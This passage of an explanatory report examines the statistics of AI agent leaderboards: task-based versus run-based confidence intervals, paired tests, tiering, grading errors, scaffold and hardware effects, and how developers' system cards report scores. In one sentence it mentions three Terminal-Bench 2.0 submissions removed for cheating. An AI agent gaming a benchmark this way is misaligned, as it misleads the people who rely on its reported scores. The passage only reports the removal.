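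### Two intervals on one leaderboard

Vrdoljak and colleagues work at Toptal, which has a network of engineers for hire. Some of those engineers wrote the 100 tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE. In each task, an agent gets a short request and must change a large, unfamiliar codebase. The grader awards partial credit, so a run scores anywhere from 0 to 1. Seven models attempted every task five times in October 2026, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash has no valid run on one task.

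The public leaderboard shows the task-based interval. The paper adds the run-based one so that readers can compare it with other benchmarks.

| Model | Score (%) | Task-based 95% interval | Run-based 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |
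| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 |

For six of the seven models, the task-based interval is 2.4 to 3.7 times as wide as the run-based one. The intervals are narrower than those in the Terminal-Bench example mainly because of partial credit. The standard deviation of Opus 5.5's task scores is about 24 points, compared with about 42 for the pass-or-fail averages in the example.

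The choice of interval affects whether the top two models appear to differ. The run-based intervals are 65.4% to 69.2% for Opus 5.5 and 62.2% to 65.2% for GPT-6 Astra. They don't overlap, and a test on each model's five full-run scores would find the 3.6-point gap significant, at p ≈ 0.02. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the two models task by task. They resampled the 100 tasks 2,000 times and got a 95% interval for the gap of −1.4 to +9.7 points. In a second test, they randomly swapped the two models' labels on individual tasks to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large, and got p = 0.20 after Holm's correction. They therefore call the top two statistically tied, and use paired tests for every claim about ranking.

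In the middle of the table, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have overlapping task-based intervals, but the paired interval for the 6.5-point gap between them is 1.6 to 10.5, which excludes zero. Pairing helped less at the top because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeed on different tasks. Their task scores have a correlation of only 0.42 and differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks.

The ±0.4 for Fable 5.1 is suspiciously small. This model was the least consistent of the seven, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs of the same task. Much of that variation cancels out over 100 tasks, as Vrdoljak and colleagues point out, but the standard deviation between full runs should still be at least 1.7 points, which makes the run-based margin at least ±1.5. The five totals probably fell close together by chance. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is imprecise, so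 the multiplier should be 2.78, from the t distribution. With 1.96, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 88% of the time. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by estimating W from the variation within each task, since five runs of each of 100 tasks provide far more information about run noise than five totals do.

Neither interval accounts for the rules for discarding runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5, 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and never with GPT-6 Astra. If they had counted those runs as failures, Opus 5.5 would have lost roughly 3 points, which is most of its lead.

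Error bars that account for repeated runs of the same task can still be narrow if they show only one standard error. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents five times on each of 37 physics tasks and calculated error bars of this kind. The top agent scored 2.22 ± 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4. The 0.14 is one standard error, so the 95% margin is about ±0.27, which is larger than the gap between the top score and some scores in the middle of the ranking. Cai and colleagues report that only the extremes of the ranking are statistically distinguishable.

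### Fixed tasks or sampled tasks

A run-based interval is correct for a claim about the 89 tasks themselves. A developer needs one to tell whether a scaffold change improved results on Terminal-Bench, and so does anyone who checks a submitted score by running the agent again. The second full set of runs also varies by chance, so in the example 95% of repeat scores would fall within 3.4 points (√2 × 2.4) of the first score, not within 2.4.

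The tasks also have to stay the same. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, it reported that nine of the 89 tasks depended on outside software or services that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight others didn't give agents enough time or computing resources for at least one valid approach. In another, the tests expected a different database language from the one specified in the instructions. The team repaired 28 tasks, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. A run-based margin of 2 or 3 points doesn't cover a change that large. A task-based interval isn't meant to cover it either, because broken tasks lower every agent's chances and this effect doesn't average out.

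A claim about other command-line work needs a task-based interval, but one objection to such intervals is that benchmark tasks are not drawn at random. This is clearly true of Terminal-Bench, where volunteers proposed tasks and reviewers chose among them. According to Snorkel AI, the builders of version 2.0 dropped easier tasks and aimed to keep the best models below 50%. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed two tasks because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Vrdoljak and colleagues likewise chose their final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. On a strict view, only the run-based interval describes a real random process.

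This objection does not apply to one reading of the task-based interval, which does not assume a larger pool of tasks. An evaluator can divide the 89 tasks at random into two halves and calculate the agent's score on each half from the existing runs. In the example, the gap between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 8.8 points and would be larger than 6 points about half the time. The task-based standard error of 4.4 points is half of that standard deviation, so it measures how much the score depends on which of the collected tasks the evaluator counts.

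Vrdoljak and colleagues describe their interval as showing how far the score would move on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks". This more ambitious reading assumes that the same contributors and reviewers could just as easily have produced another set, and that the tasks are roughly independent. The formula may give too wide an interval if builders balanced the set across subjects, and it gives too narrow a one if tasks come in related groups. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, 17 engineers wrote the 100 tasks, about six each. If tasks by the same author had a correlation of just 0.1, the intervals in the table above would need to be about a fifth wider.

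The assumption is imperfect, but it matches how readers use a leaderboard much better than the assumption that only these 89 tasks matter. A leaderboard with room for only one margin of error should print the task-based one, and it should label whichever one it prints.

Even the wider interval doesn't apply to other kinds of tasks. Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench introduced 74 tasks that its builders meant to be harder and more varied. All six models with published scores on both 2.1 and 3.0 scored 50 to 62 points lower on 3.0. Fable 5 fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. Grok 4.5 fell from 79.3%, the second-best score of the six, to 17.8%, the fourth-best. No calculation on the old tasks could have predicted these drops, because they came from a deliberate change to the benchmark's tasks. Neither interval supports a claim about "general ability", and the task-based one supports only a claim about tasks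 selected in much the same way.

### Grouped tasks and single runs

Tasks can also fall into related groups, like the issues from one software project in SWE-bench Verified. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested whether agents could find the fault that made a figure in a database wrong. Its ranking uses 64 tasks, each run twice, but the tasks are set in only 13 environments (separate databases or data projects). The paper therefore calculates intervals by resampling whole environments 4,000 times. This is similar to METR's method but simpler, since METR resamples groups of tasks, then tasks, then runs.

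GPT-5.6 Sol identified the fault in 68.8% of its runs, with an environment-based interval of 56.4% to 80.6%, or about ±12 points. The naive interval from 128 runs would be ±8 points. For all seven commercial models, the environment-based interval was wider than the naive one, by 9% to 84%. It is probably still too narrow, because standard corrections for having only 13 groups would widen it by about 15%.

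Kwok and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent had looked at enough of the evidence for it. On this score, clustering by database narrowed the interval instead of widening it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.6% with an interval of 54.1% to 63.7%, about ±5, compared with ±8.5 for the naive interval. The type of fault probably explains this. The model succeeded at least 96% of the time in four families of faults, but only 15% and 8% of the time in the other two. If each database contains a similar mix of faults, the averages for the databases will be close together, however much the results differ between faults.

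The narrow interval is reasonable for a claim about other databases with the same mix of faults, but much too narrow for a claim about other faults. The ranking covers nine of the 21 fault types in the wider DataTrace library, and the six families in the results are a tiny sample to generalise from. Giving each family equal weight and treating the six as the sample would produce a standard error of about 18 points. The choice of group therefore has to depend on the claim being made, and two defensible choices can give very different margins from the same runs.

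Running an agent only once raises another problem. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had agents adjust the settings of 30 machine learning experiments, five times per experiment. One of its measures is the share of experiments that ended up better than they started. Random search scored 48.9%, or 44 out of 90, which suggests three runs per experiment. The six models accessed through commercial interfaces all have scores that correspond to whole numbers out of 30, which is consistent with one run per experiment.

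Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved 23 experiments (Wilson interval 59% to 88%) and GPT-5.5 improved 20 (49% to 81%). Like the interval from any single full run, these already include run noise. Margins for the methods with three runs would include only a third as much. But we can't tell from a single run how much of the width comes from run noise and how much from the choice of tasks.

The main score measures how far each experiment moved from its starting result towards a published one. Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.305. Two of the 30 experiments, both on graph learning, account for 39% of that difference. Sonnet 4.6 may be better at tuning graph-learning experiments, or it may have had two lucky runs. Huai and colleagues could find out by repeating those two experiments a few times, but they would need new graph-learning tasks to show whether any advantage extends beyond these two.

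## Ranks on three agent leaderboards

Ranking one agent above another on a leaderboard is a claim about the difference between their scores, which needs its own statistical test. At the top of the best-known agent leaderboards, neighbouring entries are often less than half a point apart, and such tests rarely support the order.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested the rankings on three leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, they had task-by-task results for the 30 highest-ranked agents on 1 September 2026. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, they had the individual runs of 61 submissions, after removing three over cheating. For OSWorld-Verified, an edition of the desktop benchmark OSWorld, they had task-by-task results for seven of the top ten agents.

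### Paired tests on the top ten

A top ten contains 45 pairs of agents. Dong and colleagues ran a paired comparison on each pair and applied Holm's correction, so the clearest difference needed a p-value below 0.05/45, or about 0.001. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, no pair differed significantly, not even first and tenth place. On OSWorld-Verified, two leading agents stood apart from the rest, but no neighbouring pair differed significantly.

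Dong and colleagues also sorted the agents into tiers, groups that the benchmark can't tell apart. They went down the ranking from the top and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. Holm's correction is not strict enough for this procedure. Each leader has the highest observed score in its tier, which is usually partly due to luck, so the comparisons are biased towards finding a difference. In simulations with ten equally good agents, applying Holm's correction to just the comparisons made in this procedure produced a false split 11% to 24% of the time.

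Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the agents' names within each task, recomputes the paired statistic for every pair, and records the largest value. Many repetitions show how large that value gets when all agents are equal. An observed difference counts only if its statistic exceeds a threshold that the largest shuffled value passes 5% of the time. This test falsely separated the ten equal agents in only 3% to 6% of simulations.

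This method puts the top ten agents in one tier on SWE-bench Verified, one on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two on OSWorld-Verified. OSWorld-Verified has two tiers even though no neighbouring agents differ significantly, because the method compares each agent with the leader, not with the agent directly above it. The third agent was significantly worse than the first but not the second.

### Why the order fails before the tasks run out

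In September 2024, the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later they spanned 3.6 points. The noise had hardly fallen, since the standard error of a score on 500 tasks is 2.2 points at 50% and 1.8 points at 79%. A benchmark can no longer rank the best agents once their scores bunch together, which can happen well below 100%. In April 2026, when a developer's flagship model card last reported SWE-bench Verified, the top ten each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks.

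The ten agents have nearly equal total scores, but they don't all solve the same tasks. Together they solve 91% of the tasks, so on at least 11% of all tasks the leader fails and another agent succeeds.

Dong and colleagues say their test is far from weak, because it has 80% power to detect a gap of about 6.3 points and sorts ten entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten tiers. But 6.3 points is almost twice the span of the current top ten, so the test was likely to put all ten agents in a single tier even if their ranking is correct. The result shows that 500 tasks can't establish the order, not that the agents are equally good. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting the largest gap between neighbours, 1.4 points, would take about 10,000 tasks, and detecting a more typical gap of 0.3 points would take more than 200,000.

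The single tier on SWE-bench Verified is also borderline, since the best and worst of the top ten are probably close to being distinguishable. When Dong and colleagues redrew the tasks at random, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. That percentage is probably too high, because redrawing adds random variation on top of what the scores already contain.

Another part of the explanation is that a pass or a fail carries little information. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests whose solutions can always be improved, and its official score sorts the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and pass-or-fail scoring doesn't record by how much.

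### All pairs and neighbouring pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The August 2026 forum analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, cited in the previous section, compares 26 agents, which make 325 pairs. It resamples whole tasks so that repeated runs of a task stay together. About 77% of the pairs differed significantly, which at first seems more favourable to rankings, but 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents were too close to separate.

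Both results follow from how far apart the agents' scores are. For two agents near 65%, with five runs per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.7, as in the previous section's example, Wang's rule of thumb gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 3.6 points. A single pair therefore has to be about 7 points apart to differ significantly. According to Snorkel AI, the 142 submissions on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard have a median of 44% and range from below 10% to above 80%. With scores this spread out, about 83% of randomly chosen pairs are more than 7 points apart. Neighbouring agents are much closer together. In the forum analysis, places 5 to 13 cover only 5 points, or about 0.6 points per place.

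The two analyses also use different standards of proof. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding among all the tests. The forum analysis used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, here to 5%. With about 250 of 325 pairs significant, its p-value threshold is near 0.04, while Holm's correction for a top ten starts at 0.001. Under Holm's correction, the first pair in the example above would have to be about 12 points apart to count as significant. The milder correction suits a survey of a whole leaderboard, but as many as a dozen of the 250 differences could be false.

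The forum analysis calls the remaining 23% of pairs "statistically equivalent", but a non-significant result doesn't show that two agents are equal. To claim equivalence within 2 points, an evaluator needs a 90% interval for the difference that lies entirely between −2 and +2. With 89 tasks and a standard error of 3.6 points, that interval would be ±6 even if both agents had exactly the same score, so 89 tasks are too few to support the claim. Narrowing the interval to ±2 would take about 800 tasks. Similarly, "tied" in the work of Dong and colleagues means only that the test found no significant difference between the agents.

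### Mistakes in the grading

All these comparisons count every recorded pass as a success, but some wrong patches pass the unit tests of SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues used results from SWE-ABS, an earlier project that developed stricter tests. These rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent scoring 79% would have a true score of about 65%. The intervals in this and the previous sections don't cover this kind of error, because more runs or more tasks with equally weak tests would repeat it.

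The tests change the ranking only if they inflate some scores more than others. The rejection rate varied from 10.8% to 23.2% across the 30 agents. Some of that range is chance, but Dong and colleagues found real differences between agents of about 2 percentage points. A difference of that size changes a score by about 1.6 points, several times the typical gap between neighbouring agents.

The top tier shrank from 23 of the 30 agents under the original tests to five under the stricter tests. The 18 agents that dropped out remained almost indistinguishable from each other, with a significant difference in only one of their 153 pairs. Stricter tests can therefore reveal a leading group that is not visible with weaker tests.

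The stricter tests revealed much less about individual places. Of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, 8 swapped order under these tests. But about 8 also swapped when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random. Almost any change of this size would have reshuffled neighbours, so the new order is no more trustworthy than the old one.

The analysis assumes the stricter tests are correct. If they reject some valid patches, the 17.7% figure is too high. Graders also fail some correct runs. In an OSWorld audit that Dong and colleagues cite, about one in six failed runs should have passed.

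Passing unit tests also doesn't mean a patch is good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing which patches came from an AI. As a control, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7.

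This standard error is too small because it treats the 68% as exact, as METR acknowledges. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of almost 7 points. Including that error raises the standard error of the gap to about 4.3 points and widens the 95% interval from about 19–29 points to about 16–33, which is still far from zero.

The size of the loss differed between models, which matters for ranking. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the additional patches were of poor quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce mergeable work, because each had a single attempt without feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study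 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the loss may differ for current models.

### Scaffolds and computing resources

Each entry on these leaderboards is a model run in a particular scaffold. For models that appear on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in more than one scaffold, the forum analysis measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores. The last column of the table shows the estimated average gap that chance alone would produce, using the standard error of 3.6 points from the example above.

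| Model | Scaffolds | Best minus worst (points) | Expected from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 5.3 |

The first two distances are far too large to be due to chance, and the third probably is too. The last two are about what chance would produce. According to the forum analysis, buyers should focus on choosing a scaffold rather than on choosing between the top two agents. The data support this for some models but not for all five, and the entries may have differed in other settings too. But a 15-point range for one model is three times the distance between places 5 and 13, so a difference of a few places on this leaderboard is very weak evidence of which *model* is better.

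An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with one Claude model, one scaffold and the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark lists a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. The engineers tried six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit, and the score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict one (p < 0.01).

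Under the strict resource limit, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure problems, such as the system shutting down a container that briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limit cut these failures to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, since most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased the score faster than it reduced these failures, because agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which fails under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The resource limit therefore affects agents' relative performance as well as their overall scores.

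The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems, each run ten times, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is still more than the largest gap between adjacent entries in the SWE-bench Verified top ten.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. This is reasonable as a warning about hardware but too lenient as a general rule for Terminal-Bench. Anthropic puts naive intervals at 1 to 2 points, but the naive 95% margin for five runs of 89 tasks is ±4.4 points near a score of 65%. Even on identical hardware, two agents would have to be about 7 points apart to be distinguishable.

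The Terminal-Bench maintainers have adopted Anthropic's method of setting limits. For version 4.0, they first ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that don't affect the results, including eight hours of working time for every task. Earlier repairs show how much such faults can affect results. After Terminal-Bench fixed 28 tasks for version 2.1, at least one agent could solve each task, including several that no agent had solved before.

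### More tasks, more scaffolds or finer grades

The forum analysis blames the unresolved ranks on too few tasks. The title of the study by Hardy and colleagues includes the warning that more tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard. They use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores by source. For ranking models on one benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds, reliability is

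V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(ns)]

V(model) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, which the ranking should capture. The next two variances arise because some models do unusually well on certain tasks or in certain scaffolds. The last includes chance variation between runs.

Adding tasks reduces every noise term except the one for scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with results from two scaffolds, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The formula implies that the scaffold variance there is about 11 times the model variance, and that a reliability of 0.75 would require more than 30 scaffolds. These numbers are very rough because they come from only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' 95% range for how well two scaffolds agree on the model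 ranking on this benchmark runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

This is consistent with the forum analysis, which ranks combinations of model and scaffold. In such a ranking, the leaderboard should measure how well the two match, and adding tasks reduces all the remaining noise. More tasks therefore help someone buying a finished agent, but finding out which model is best requires more scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks to rank models on varied work. With the same number of tasks, using nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144 instead of more than $47,000. Their adjusted ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.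 But each of the four comparisons used only 6 to 20 models, and all four intervals for the improvement include zero.

Dong and colleagues prefer to get more information out of each task. For a task that produces a quantity J, such as the speed of a program, they propose the score

log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀)

where J₀ is a baseline and J₁ is a strong reference solution. A negative score becomes 0, a score above 3 becomes 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. Suppose the reference makes a program four times as fast as the baseline. An agent that doubles the speed gets 0.5, one that matches the reference gets 1, and one that reaches sixteen times the speed gets 2. A pass mark at the reference would treat the last two alike.

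On ALE-Bench, this score restored the three tiers that pass-or-fail grading had merged. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's result worked less well. It split the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest. On MLE-bench, where agents compete for medals in machine learning contests, the finer score produced only three tiers, compared with four under pass-or-fail grading. The finer score helps mainly where most of the leading agents already pass.

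Finer grading is also limited to tasks that measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues found 18 such tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. They reran 13 of the 18 with four models, three times per task. On one portfolio calculation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, the finer measure separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three under pass or fail. The result for the additional pair, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was borderline (p = 0.031), and the two were not separated when only passing runs counted. The case for finer grades is therefore stronger for comparing models on single tasks than for ranking them overall.

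The usual remedy is to replace the easy tasks, but this improves the ranking only if the agents differ on the new tasks. Removing tasks that all the latest models always solve, as the Terminal-Bench maintainers did for version 4.0, keeps the benchmark cheap to run but can't help rank those models. A task that two agents always solve adds nothing to the difference between them, so removing it increases the gap in percentage points and the margin of error by the same proportion.

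### Stable order, unresolved top places

A leaderboard's overall order can be very stable while its top places remain undecided. The scores of the 142 submissions on Terminal-Bench 2.0 have a standard deviation of about 22 points. In the example used above, the noise in one agent's score is about 2.6 points, leaving out the task difficulty that all agents share. Real differences therefore account for almost 99% of the variance, in line with the 93.5% to 99.4% that Hardy and colleagues found for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. But the scores of the nine agents in places 5 to 13 have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, less than the noise in each score.

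Hardy and colleagues note that rankings are less reliable when competitors are close together, however good the benchmark is. In their pooled analysis, many neighbouring models had about an even chance of being in the opposite order. Similarly, in the Terminal-Bench example, if nothing else is known about two agents, a lead of 0.6 points means a 57% chance that the one ahead is really better. A lead of 5 points, the gap between 5th and 13th place, raises that chance to about 91%.

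Those probabilities are also a reason not to replace ranks with tiers alone. The agents in places 5 and 13 would share a tier, but someone choosing between them should prefer the one with the higher score if cost and everything else were equal. Sharing a tier means only that the difference between two agents has not met a strict standard of proof. Tier boundaries can also mislead. The second and third agents on OSWorld-Verified are in different tiers, although the difference between them is not significant. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 23 agents, which is too many to help a buyer much.

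Numbered ranks are worse, because they present a 57% chance and a near-certainty in the same way. A leaderboard could keep the order by score and show each agent's paired difference from the leader with its 95% interval. Readers could then see both the best guess and how uncertain it is. Tiers work well alongside that column and are safer for a headline, since the data can support a claim like "one of five leading agents".

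Cost can often distinguish agents that are tied on accuracy. Six of the tied top-ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 log their token use, and their median use per run varies by a factor of 7.3. For the four with list prices, Dong and colleagues put the median cost per run between $0.44 and $2.47, with significant differences between every pair.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on a composite index

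Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise from any one of them, but the leaders can still be too close to rank. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses all available scores to jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026 with a score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162.

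Epoch AI calculates 90% intervals for the index by resampling. Its data from 1 September 2026 predate both leaders but include intervals for the models just below them. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are about as wide, roughly ±3 points, they overlap for most of their length.

The overlap alone doesn't show whether the lead is significant, because the two models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and their errors are probably correlated. If the errors were independent, the 2-point lead would have a standard error of about 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.45. The errors would need a correlation of about 0.8 for the lead to be significant even at the 10% level. The scores are also rounded, so the lead could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. Because Epoch AI fits all the models together,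 a model's score can shift without any new results for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by about a point between the two sets of figures. Scores of 166 and 164 support the claim that Astra is probably ahead, but not that it is the most capable model.

The order also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. On software engineering alone, Lee gives Fable 5.1 the lead by 167 to 164, while Astra has the record in mathematics with 170. Both models score 53 in a separate composite index from Artificial Analysis, an AI benchmarking company.

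## What developers' system cards say about their own scores

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and general capabilities such as coding.

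The scores in a card's chapter on general capabilities, which covers more than 30 benchmarks, help to sell the model. Those in the chapters on dangerous capabilities help the developer decide whether to release it, and with what protections. For example, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level needs safeguards even for use inside the company.

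A coding benchmark score that is too high by chance makes a model look better than it is, but a score that is too low by chance on a test of dangerous capabilities could leave a dangerous model with weak protections.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report uncertainty for some of their scores. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, which try to trick the model into giving harmful help, and describes a decline on one image-safety test as not statistically significant. Anthropic, where Miller wrote his guide to error bars, describes a small drop in factual accuracy as within error bars. But when developers announce a model's lead at launch, they usually give percentages without error bars.

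### Where the compared scores come from

Anthropic generally takes scores for other developers' models from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the evaluation itself. An advantage of copying is that each developer has an incentive to choose a scaffold that suits its own model. But Anthropic's score and the copied one may then differ in scaffold, computing resources and number of runs, and a copied total can't be used in a paired comparison.

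In June, R&D World (2026) published a table that combines scores reported by different developers. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, it lists 84.3% for Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's system card, and 83.4% for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's launch materials. The GPT-5.5 score is for the model running in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI.

The same table lists a score of 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards. When a safety classifier stops Fable 5 in the middle of a task, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, and R&D World attributes the 3.7-point gap to this. Noise could also explain the gap if each task was run only once. At an intraclass correlation of 0.7, as in the earlier Terminal-Bench examples, the gap would then have a standard error of about 2.8 points from run noise. With five runs per task, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points, and the gap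 would be clear evidence of a difference.

Evaluators differ in how they treat these handovers to a fallback model. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes them. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, the leaderboard results for the newer Fable 5.2 leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. OpenAI pointed out this omission when it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

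The effect of leaving out nine tasks depends on the size of the benchmark. If Fable 5.2 scored r on the remaining tasks and would have scored f on the nine, its score on all N tasks would be

r + (9/N)(f − r)

If the benchmark had 100 tasks and r was 50%, counting the nine would move the score by up to 4.5 points in either direction, so OpenAI's lead could be anything from 1 to 10 points. With 1,000 tasks, the shift would be less than half a point. The fairest comparison of the models themselves would leave the same nine tasks out of both scores. But a buyer would get the fallback model on such tasks, so should want them counted.

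The choice of settings can also raise a score. Current models have an effort setting that controls how much work they put into a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 corrected the level at which Fable 5 did best on the benchmark Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". A developer who tries several settings and publishes the best result will, on average, overstate the score. The KTH study of SWE-bench Verified found median run noise of 1.5 points. With that much noise and four equally good settings, the best of four single runs would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) avoids this problem by quoting Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at their top effort settings, whatever the results. Their rounded index scores are 60 and 59, respectively.

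A margin of error doesn't account for mistakes in how a test was set up or reported. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures labeled "Mythos" that should have been labeled "Fable". OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that readers generally shouldn't compare safety scores across cards.

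### A lead of 0.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1

The 0.9-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a good test case because the benchmark is known to have 89 tasks. The number of runs per task matters less, but it can be partly inferred from the scores. OpenAI's 83.4% for GPT-5.5 doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 89, but it does match 371 successes in 445 runs, which is consistent with five runs per task. Fable 5's 84.3% matches 75 tasks out of 89, which is consistent with any number of runs per task.

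Assume five runs per task for both models and an intraclass correlation of 0.7. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.843 × 0.157 = 0.132 for Fable 5 and 0.834 × 0.166 = 0.138 for GPT-5.5. Averaging five runs of each task leaves 76% of that variance (0.7 + 0.3/5). The unpaired standard error of the difference is therefore

√(0.76 × (0.132 + 0.138)/89) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 95% interval for the 0.9-point lead runs from −8.5 to +10.3 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing the results by task reduces the standard error to about 2.8 points and narrows the interval to −4.6 to +6.4. The lead isn't established even for these exact 89 tasks, because run-to-run noise alone gives the difference a margin of about ±2.6 points.

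Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is larger, at 4.6 points, but the paired interval still includes zero, running from about −0.6 to +9.8. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to 0.4 points if we use its public leaderboard score of 83.8%.

A proper paired test needs each model's number of runs and successes on each task, with the same task names in both lists. If each model ran each task once, four counts are enough: the tasks both models solved, the tasks neither solved, the tasks only the first solved, and the tasks only the second solved. Both developers would also have to list any runs they discarded or repeated. With results by task, anyone could do the calculation in minutes.

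### How many tasks the announced leads would need

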